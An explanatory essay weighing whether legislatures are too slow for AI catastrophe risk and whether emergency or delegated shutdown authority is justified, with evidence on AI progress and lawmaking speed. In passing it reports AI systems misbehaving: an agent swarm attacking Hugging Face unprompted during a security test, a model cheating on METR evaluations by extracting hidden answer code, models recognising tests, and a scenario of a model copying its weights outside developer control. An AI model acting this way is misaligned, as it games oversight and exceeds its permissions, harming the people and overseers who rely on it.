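# Whether Democracy Is Too Slow for AI Risk, and the Case for Emergency Authority

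## The argument from speed and the kinds of authority it calls for

Some people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) argue that legislatures cannot keep up with the technology, so governments need authority to act on it faster than ordinary lawmaking allows. They have in mind expert agencies that could stop a dangerous system without a new legislative vote, or emergency powers. Their opponents answer that emergency rule leads to mistakes, invites abuse and tends to continue after the reason for it has passed.

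The dispute reached the floor of the United States Senate on December 2, 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called AI a national emergency. His statement had no legal effect, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare one (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders wanted a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking), but it had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders planned to bring the bill back in January. But the Associated Press found no clear consensus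 among lawmakers on which ideas could go into a final law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. A single general model can write computer code, summarise documents and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI software usually did one job. Developers produce these abilities through training instead of programming them by hand. They feed large amounts of text and other data through a network of simple computing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the network gets something wrong. These connection strengths, called "weights", are in effect the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it.

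Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors. Legislators have looked to the scale of training to decide which systems a law should cover. The House version of Sanders's bill would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

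Developers cannot fully predict what a model will do because its abilities emerge during training. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed in testing until after release.

The feared catastrophes are mainly of two sorts, loss of control and mass-casualty misuse. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Such a scenario could begin with a model learning a goal its developers did not intend. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This error is harmless in a game, but elsewhere the harm it could do depends on what the system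 can access. A customer-service chatbot can do little, whereas a system with access to cloud computing might obtain more computers or copy its own weights to computers outside the developer's control. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk, though they were improving in relevant areas.

Mass-casualty misuse means using a model to kill on a large scale, and the usual example is biological weapons. General AI models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It remains unclear how much material obstacles still hold people back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that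 improving AI abilities in tasks such as pathogen design are reducing the expertise needed for misuse.

Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier AI company Anthropic, has given specific reasons to expect this within a few years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a security test, a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet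 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei sells the technology he warns about, and readers disagree about whether that makes his warnings more or less credible. But others in the industry are worried too. The Los Angeles Times quoted Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Other estimates have no date, such as the one-in-four chance of a very bad future that Amodei gave in 2025.

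Expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

### Four ways for a government to act

A government that wants to stop a dangerous AI system quickly has at least four legal routes, which differ in who decides and how much the legislature has settled beforehand. People on both sides of the dispute often speak of "acting fast" as if there were only one way to do it.

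In an ordinary statute, such as a law requiring drivers to wear seat belts, the legislature writes the rule itself. Representatives debate the rule, vote on it and answer for it, and they must repeat the process to change it. A ban on superintelligence would be a statute of this kind.

Delegation means that a statute gives an agency or minister the power to make binding decisions within set limits. For example, Congress has set out what a drug manufacturer must show, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration decide whether each drug qualifies, so Congress does not vote on each new medicine. Amodei has proposed something similar for AI. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, published by Common Dreams, reports that his plan of November 2026 included independent safety tests, government authority to block models that fail them, and a possible wait of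 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

A standing emergency power also comes from a statute, but officials cannot use it until someone finds that its trigger, the condition set out in the law, has been met. For example, a fire marshal who finds the exits of a crowded nightclub chained shut can typically close it that night without a new law or an emergency declaration, but has no such power over a club with clear exits. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would create a similar power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised as a risky action by the model that its developer did not intend.

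An emergency declaration works differently. The formal act of declaring unlocks powers that already exist in other laws, and the authors of those laws may have had something quite different in mind. In 2003 Congress, thinking mainly of soldiers, allowed the education secretary to waive student-loan rules in a war or national emergency. After the president declared an emergency over Covid-19 in 2020, the Education Department used that law to prolong a pause on payments for tens of millions of borrowers. A president who declared an AI emergency would likewise get whatever powers Congress had already attached to such declarations, whether or not they suited AI. (Sanders used the word for another purpose. He was asking Congress for an ordinary statute.)

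A fire marshal can act quickly because the debate over when an official may close a building took place years earlier. New delegations and standing powers for AI would first have to pass the legislature. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Only powers already in law are available immediately. They include those unlocked by an emergency declaration and some older delegated powers, such as the one used for the June 2026 export order that took two AI models offline.

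### The five premises

The argument from speed runs as follows.

- P1. Dangerous AI capability can arrive within months.
- P2. Legislatures take years to pass binding law.
- P3. The harm may be irreversible, so correcting it late fails.
- P4. Some other authority can act faster, and well enough.
- P5. The errors and abuses of that authority would cost less than the delay.
- Conclusion: government should grant that authority.

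Speakers seldom state the whole argument. They usually assert P1 and P2, imply P3 and go straight to the conclusion, so P4 and P5, which are about government rather than AI, get the least attention.

P1 requires that the step from a tolerable system to a catastrophic one can be short and can come without much warning, which is a narrower claim than that AI is progressing quickly. P2 concerns the time from the first serious concern to a law that binds someone. Together they imply that a catastrophic system could arrive before the law can respond, and the section on the pacing problem covers whether this gap is real and general. The two sections after it are about P2. The first covers how long legislatures take and why, and the second covers what public deliberation achieves and whether a legislature could do it quickly.

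Most regulation does not rely on P3. A car maker sells a faulty brake, some people crash, and the authorities order a recall, which comes too late for the victims but protects nearly everyone else. Under P3, AI catastrophes leave no room for this kind of correction. Banning the model that helped design a pathogen would not end the pandemic. Bengio and colleagues stress that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Loss of control is by definition irreversible, or nearly so. If P3 is true, governments have to act before any harm has occurred, and the section on what counts as an emergency examines whether they can justify that.

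P4 contains two claims, one about speed and one about competence, since an authority can be fast and incompetent. Mengesha and colleagues describe a case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect this, and some agency has to be responsible for responding, with the legal power to compel the cloud provider and order a shutdown. They argue that states must settle who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before such a crisis. In a pilot study, they rated whether governments could respond to various AI crises without special preparation. Existing institutions looked better placed for biological and cyber crises than for loss of control. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, the team did the rating itself, and it treats the results as tentative. The sections on expert agencies, proposed shutdown powers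 and the June 2026 order test P4.

P5 is a comparison, and it may help to write it as one. Let *p* be the chance that a catastrophe comes before the legislature has acted, *q* the chance that the faster authority would prevent it, and *L* the loss if it happens. Let *E* be the expected cost of the authority's honest mistakes, and *A* the expected cost of its abuse, including the cost of powers that persist after their reason has gone. The argument from speed then requires that

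*p* × *q* × *L* > *E* + *A*.

P1 and P2 are claims about *p*, P3 is a reason to think *L* very large, and P4 is a claim about *q*. None of these quantities has an agreed value, but the inequality helps show why each side's argument fails to persuade the other. Someone who counts human extinction in *L* can accept a small *p* and still find the left side overwhelming. A critic can reply that *A* has no obvious ceiling either, because a government that has escaped its legal limits may be as hard to correct as an AI system that has escaped its developer. Even scientists who take the risks seriously worry about *E*. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Later sections cover who decides and under what law, how emergency measures have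 turned out, how temporary authority becomes permanent, and which rules might keep *E* and *A* down without giving up the speed.

A premise may also hold for one kind of authority but not for another. An expert agency with technical staff might satisfy P4 but take years to create. A government can declare an emergency right away, but the powers this unlocks may be poorly suited to AI, and P5 is harder to defend for a power whose limits were written without AI in mind.

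Some people who accept P1 to P3 would rather have slower AI than a faster government. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented a halt to new AI data centres as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Phil Aroneanu, who directs the campaign group Irreplaceable, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. Amodei wants to slow frontier AI development, partly to give the public more time to deliberate, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A binding moratorium would itself need an act of Congress, so its supporters also have to address P2.

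## The pacing problem: whether law falls behind technology

P1 and P2 together describe what scholars call the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. Lawyers had the same worry about railways, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. Much of what they wrote is useful for AI, though not all of it supports faster government.

### From Collingridge to the pacing problem

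Discussions of the pacing problem usually start with David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980), which described a "dilemma of control". People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they have little idea what harm it will do. By the time they find out, it may be too deeply embedded to alter. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later difficulty to groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue. A city council in 1900 could easily have kept cars out but had no reason to, while a council that tried it today would face opposition from commuters, garage owners and residents of suburbs built around driving.

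Collingridge advised people who must decide in ignorance to choose options they can later reverse or correct, rather than rely on better prediction. In the dispute over AI, this advice counts against publishing the weights of a powerful model, which nobody can take back, but also against creating an emergency power that its holder may refuse to give up.

The claim about relative speed came later, in a 2009 book by Larry Downes. He called it the "Law of Disruption" and held that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer, who quotes Downes in a 2018 essay for Technology Liberation Front, gives three causes: inventions build on one another, the public soon refuses to give them up, and American government has accumulated so many layers of rules that it adapts slowly. Thierer considers the gap mostly beneficial because it keeps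 outdated rules from being applied to new products. He accepts that some harms call for oversight, which he would provide largely through industry standards and agency guidance.

The phrase "pacing problem" appears in the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). Gary Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), distinguishes problems that fall under outdated rules from problems that nobody meaningfully oversees. A well-known American example of an outdated rule is the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare, but later evidence suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. The courts would not let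 regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, had already objected to picturing law and technology as running a race, because neither has a measurable stage of progress. Nobody needed a law for vehicles on fixed tracks before there were trains, and the electric can opener has never needed its own law. In her account, legal problems start when a technology lets people do something they could not do before. The new activity may call for a special law, or it may be unclear how an old law applies. For example, lawyers once wondered whether computer data counted as "writing" under statutes requiring written contracts. An old rule may also cover too much or too little, or lose its justification. Favaretto Salvador (2026) repeats her example of California's legal presumptions about who a child's father is, which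 paternity tests made obsolete.

### What "behind" means for AI

People who complain that the law is behind AI may mean that no rule exists, that the rule is out of date, or that lawmakers do not know enough to write one. These problems need different remedies, and a faster authority helps with only some of them.

Where no rule exists, a legislature can pass one or delegate the job, and the AI Kill Switch Act would fill such a gap. When a rule is out of date, somebody has to be able to revise it. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) use the example of AI bills in California and New York that based duties on the amount of computation used to train a model. The drafters wanted to cover only the very largest models, but many more have passed or will soon pass the threshold. An agency with delegated power could change the threshold without a new legislative vote,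 though American agencies can also be slow to change their rules.

Ignorance is harder to fix. An official who can shut down any model in an afternoon still has to know which one to shut down. Tests, disclosure duties and technical staff would help, and time might too. If lack of knowledge is the main thing holding lawmakers back, faster decisions will probably be worse, which raises *E* (the expected cost of honest mistakes) in the inequality for P5.

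### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, then estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length is the model's "time horizon", and recent estimates have it doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates about seven months for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

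In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The gains continued on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as coding. Models did worse where success takes judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

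Cheating makes the figures even less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A model that cheats has failed the task, but extracting hidden code is also a skill that worries people who fear loss of control.

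The strongest evidence for P1 comes from inside Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI use accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. METR called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The underlying index favours tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR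 considered most useful.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete internally with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published comparable detail, so he and Mowshowitz are partly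 describing different companies.

Many forecasters expect slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the survey defined it as an AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and P1 requires much less. A model that was mediocre at most jobs but excellent at designing pathogens would satisfy P1.

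Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, Common Dreams reports. His warning is a version of P1 with a deadline. It is one expert's judgement, and other experts disagree, so it is probably some evidence for P1 but does not settle the matter. It also fits poorly with P2, since there is little point in warning Congress unless it can pass a law within a year.

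On this evidence, P1 is plausible but unproven. Models are improving very quickly at tasks that a computer can check, and the pace at Anthropic seems to have picked up. Nobody has shown that a catastrophic capability is only months away, and the most direct evidence on this is mostly not public.

### What a 40-month law would face

A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. If a law takes *T* months and a measure of AI ability doubles every *d* months, the measure doubles *T*/*d* times while lawmakers are at work, and grows by a factor of

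2^(*T*/*d*).

Suppose a law takes 40 months, about as long as the European Union's AI Act. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every 4 months, it would grow about 1,000-fold in that time, from one hour to about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. If it doubles every 7 months, it would grow about 50-fold, from one hour to a little over a working week. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Both figures also assume that the trend holds for more than three years, and nobody knows whether it will.

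This does not mean the danger grows 1,000-fold. Time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and danger depends much more on which tasks they are and what the system can access. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software in an hour could be far more dangerous than one that can do six months of bookkeeping, despite its shorter horizon.

P1 depends on the distance between today's models and the level at which a catastrophe becomes possible, which METR's trend doesn't show. If that level were 10 times today's horizon, models would reach it in about 13 months at the faster rate or 23 at the slower one, and a 40-month law would be too late in both cases. If it were a million times today's horizon, models would need about 80 months even at the faster rate, and the law would be in place years earlier. The calculation better supports the complaint that rules go out of date, because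 a legislator who starts drafting today would be describing systems very unlike the ones the law will eventually cover.

### Reasons not to hurry

Some lawyers think the gap is much smaller than this suggests. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law on fraud, negligence, contract and defamation already applies to people who do harm with AI, as it did with earlier machines. If a chatbot's output ruins someone's reputation, a court can ask, as usual, whether the company was at fault. Joshua Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, likewise holds that "Law can keep up". The policy analyst Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, points out that American regulators have applied existing law to algorithms, as in the Justice Department's win over Meta on bias in housing advertisements and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with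 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

This seems right for most of the harm that AI does now. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because courts mostly act after an injury. Fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand, but a company can lose only what it is worth, so a trillion-dollar claim deters it little more than one that would bankrupt it. Dickinson and Frazier allow for something like this, since they would accept narrow, temporary statutes for risks that are truly new and systemic.

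In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) applies an idea from finance to regulation. A firm that can invest now or later holds what economists call a real option, which is worth money because the firm can decide later with better information. Rinehart thinks regulators hold the same kind of option and often do best to keep it open.

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would permanently cost society $40 billion in lost benefits whenever it passed. There is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it will do $100 billion of harm without the rule, $10 billion of it in the first year. Passing the rule now costs $40 billion, and never passing it costs $50 billion on average. But if a year's experience would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, the legislature could wait and pass the rule only if needed. Waiting costs nothing if the technology proves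 safe, and $50 billion if it proves dangerous ($10 billion of harm plus $40 billion for the rule). The average is $25 billion, so waiting is the best choice.

If the whole $100 billion of harm instead falls in the first year and nobody can undo it, the legislature that waits learns the truth too late to act on it. The average cost of waiting rises to $50 billion, so it is better to pass the rule now for $40 billion. This is how P3 undermines the argument for waiting. Rinehart and the people who fear a catastrophe therefore disagree mainly about whether the first serious harm from AI will be small enough to learn from.

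Waiting is also worthwhile only if the legislature learns something in the meantime. In the original example, a legislature that learned nothing during the year and then passed the rule anyway would face an average cost of $45 billion, more than if it had acted at once. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether tests reveal dangerous abilities, which is less likely when models cheat on tests or recognise them. Rinehart replies that, for existential risk, detection matters more than prevention. But detection is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it in time, which is the question in P4.

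Rules that legislatures pass early can also be hard to change later. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at sophisticated criminals breaking into sensitive computer systems. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. As computers became common at work, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked her personal email there, against company policy, had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for personal reasons. Dickinson and Frazier call such laws "sticky", because businesses organise themselves around them and inertia keeps even the bad ones in place.

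Marchant and Dickinson share largely the same worry, that rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Marchant wants the law to adapt faster, while Dickinson would rather have fewer technology-specific laws. Martin Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only if certain things happen, such as safety rules that tighten as models become more capable. (Several AI companies have made voluntary "if-then" commitments along these lines.) Legislators would not have to predict what will happen, but they would still have to choose the right warning signs in advance, which takes some of the knowledge they lack.

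### Slowing the technology instead

The gap would also close if the technology slowed down. Marchant considered this in 2011 and thought history made it highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic, psychological or military value. AI has all three, but the idea has gained support. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* argued for it in July 2026, and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

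The doubling calculation gives a rough idea of how much a slowdown would help. Amodei's later plan included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. If each generation of models doubles the time horizon and takes four months to build, a 90-day wait that stopped all progress would stretch the doubling time to about seven months. Growth over 40 months would then fall from about 1,000-fold to about 50-fold. The real effect would presumably be smaller, because human researchers would carry on working during the wait. Holding growth to fourfold would require a doubling time of 20 months, five times what it is now.

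It is too early to say whether companies will slow down voluntarily. METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving at twice its former speed covers the period only up to October, weeks after Amodei's essay, and two of his three steps depend on other companies or governments. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian is sceptical of industry leaders who ask for caution in general terms. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November about losing control of superintelligence, Fithian complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wants developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China, so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". He wants democratic government to make that decision because he does not trust the companies to.

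## How slow legislatures are, and why

Some good examples support P2, the premise that legislatures take years to pass binding law. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and by December 2026 the United States Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI statute. But legislatures have also passed some very large laws in under ten days. The reasons for the difference matter to the argument from speed, because a faster authority would remove only some causes of delay.

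### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. It then needed approval from the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, and from the elected European Parliament. The governments settled their position in December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The two sides negotiated until that December, and the final votes, legal editing and publication took nearly eight more months. According to the same timeline, the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. That was 1,198 days after the proposal.

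The Commission's text regulated AI mainly by its use. It would have put strict duties on software that screens job applicants, for example, and almost none on spam filters. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, did not fit this approach, because people use a general chatbot for almost anything. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The Council had already added some provisions on general-purpose AI. Parliament went further, with layered rules that covered the models behind products like ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. Several governments, including France, Germany and Italy, challenged Parliament's position, and general-purpose AI became one of the most disputed subjects in the talks, which ended with a 36-hour session.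 The resulting duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

Those 32 months are good evidence for P2. But if the EU had quickly passed the Commission's original text, the Act would have contained no duties aimed at general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to start amending it almost at once. Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. Companies must meet its duties before anyone is hurt, but legislators wrote much of the part on general-purpose models in reaction to a product already on the market.

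Delays continued after the Act passed. Its strict duties for high-risk uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but many of the technical standards that companies needed were unfinished. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the EU separated this measure from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that it would take effect before the original deadline. It took effect six days before that deadline. Employers that screen applicants with AI will now face the strict duties from December 2, 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

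The institutions that took 1,198 days to make the law took 250 to postpone part of it. Changing a date is much easier than writing a law, but the fixed deadline probably helped too. Parliament approved the measure by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). During the negotiations, the two sides also added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. The ban was to apply from December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission's proposal. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which the delay does not fix.

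### Laws that passed in days

The table below gives the number of days from a bill's introduction to its signature or royal assent. For the EU and Chinese measures, the count runs from the first published proposal to entry into force. The four fastest laws are famous partly for their speed, so they show what a legislature can do in a crisis rather than what it usually does.

| Law | Start | Finish | Days | Scrutiny |
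|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act (US) | March 9, 1933 | March 9, 1933 | 0 | About 40 minutes of House debate, with almost no copies of the bill |
| USA PATRIOT Act (US) | October 23, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 3 | No committee report on the final text |
| Coronavirus Act (UK) | March 19, 2020 | March 25, 2020 | 6 | All House of Commons stages in one day |
| CARES Act (US) | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 | Negotiation among leaders, no committee hearings on the text |
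| Generative AI rules (China) | April 11, 2023 | August 15, 2023 | 126 | A month of public comment, no vote in the legislature |
| Postponement of high-risk duties (EU) | November 19, 2025 | July 27, 2026 | 250 | Votes in Parliament and Council, on a fast track |
| SB 53, frontier AI (California) | January 7, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 265 | Committee hearings, after an expert report |
| RAISE Act, frontier AI (New York) | March 5, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | 289 | Ordinary passage, then bargaining with the governor |
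| HB 3773, AI in employment (Illinois) | February 17, 2023 | August 9, 2024 | 539 | Ordinary passage through both chambers |
| AI Act (EU) | April 21, 2021 | August 1, 2024 | 1,198 | Committees, public consultation and six months of negotiation |

In March 1933, with banks closed across the United States, the chairman of the House banking committee read the rescue bill aloud from what was reportedly the only copy in the chamber. The Senate passed it that evening, 73 to 7. In 2001 the House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more limited antiterrorism bill, but House leaders replaced it overnight with one closer to what the Senate and the administration wanted. Congress passed the final PATRIOT Act two weeks later, and many members had no time to read it before they voted. The CARES Act committed about $2.2 trillion, and the Senate passed it 96 to 0.

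These short intervals leave out a lot of earlier work. Officials from the outgoing Hoover administration helped draft the banking bill. The Justice Department had asked Congress for some of the PATRIOT Act's powers years before the September 11 attacks, and the British government already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. The laws passed quickly partly because of fear and partly because text was ready. Legislatures could prepare AI bills in the same way, though drafters would have to guess what the crisis will look like.

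State legislatures have been much quicker than the EU. California and New York each passed a law on frontier AI in less than ten months, and both laws make developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California took longer if the count includes an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took 600 days, which is still half as long as the EU. The Illinois law is narrower and concerns discrimination by employers who use AI.

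China's 126 days are weaker evidence about legislatures, because the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the rules under earlier statutes. This was delegation, so the speed bears more on P4 than on P2. Even so, the month of public comment changed the rules. The April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, but the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy.

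### Three causes of delay

Some delay comes from deliberation. Legislators hear witnesses, learn how a rule would affect people they had not considered, and redraft it. Other delay comes from veto points, the people or bodies that must agree before a bill can become law. In Congress these include the committees, both chambers, the 60 senators usually needed to end debate, and the president. Finally, the leaders who decide which bills get a vote may not want the law. It is hard to tell from outside which of the three is holding up a bill.

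EU leaders generally wanted an AI Act, so its 1,198 days were spent mostly on deliberation and on getting two institutions and 27 governments to agree. In California, the governor vetoed an AI bill, and the following year was spent partly on deliberation.

Congress's speed is harder to judge, because it has deliberated about AI for years but has also passed some laws. A charter for a January 2026 hearing of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) mentions an earlier bipartisan report with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. Congress also passed a law to coordinate federal AI research as part of the annual defence bill. In 2025 it took about four months to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Nearly everyone supported that law.

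A Senate episode in September 2026 shows how the three causes combine. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wanted a law requiring advanced AI systems to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies, not the government. He asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could cause more delay.

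Paul acted as a veto point, but his question about prescription software was reasonable, and a few weeks of committee work might have answered it. One senator could not have stopped the bill alone if Senate leaders had given it floor time. A day earlier, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of three Senate AI bills had a timetable for a vote.

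### Congress and the president in autumn 2026

Congressional leaders gave several reasons for not moving quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate", and warned that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal far enough along for a vote. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

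Johnson also said that Congress lacked expertise on AI because its members do not work inside the frontier labs (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). A supporter of expert agencies could make the same point, but Johnson concluded that the companies could look after themselves.

Some members of Congress were willing to act. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, according to Kight and colleagues. He and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a bill that would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. House leaders, however, showed no sign of keeping members in Washington to work on AI. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill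 before the November elections would be impossible.

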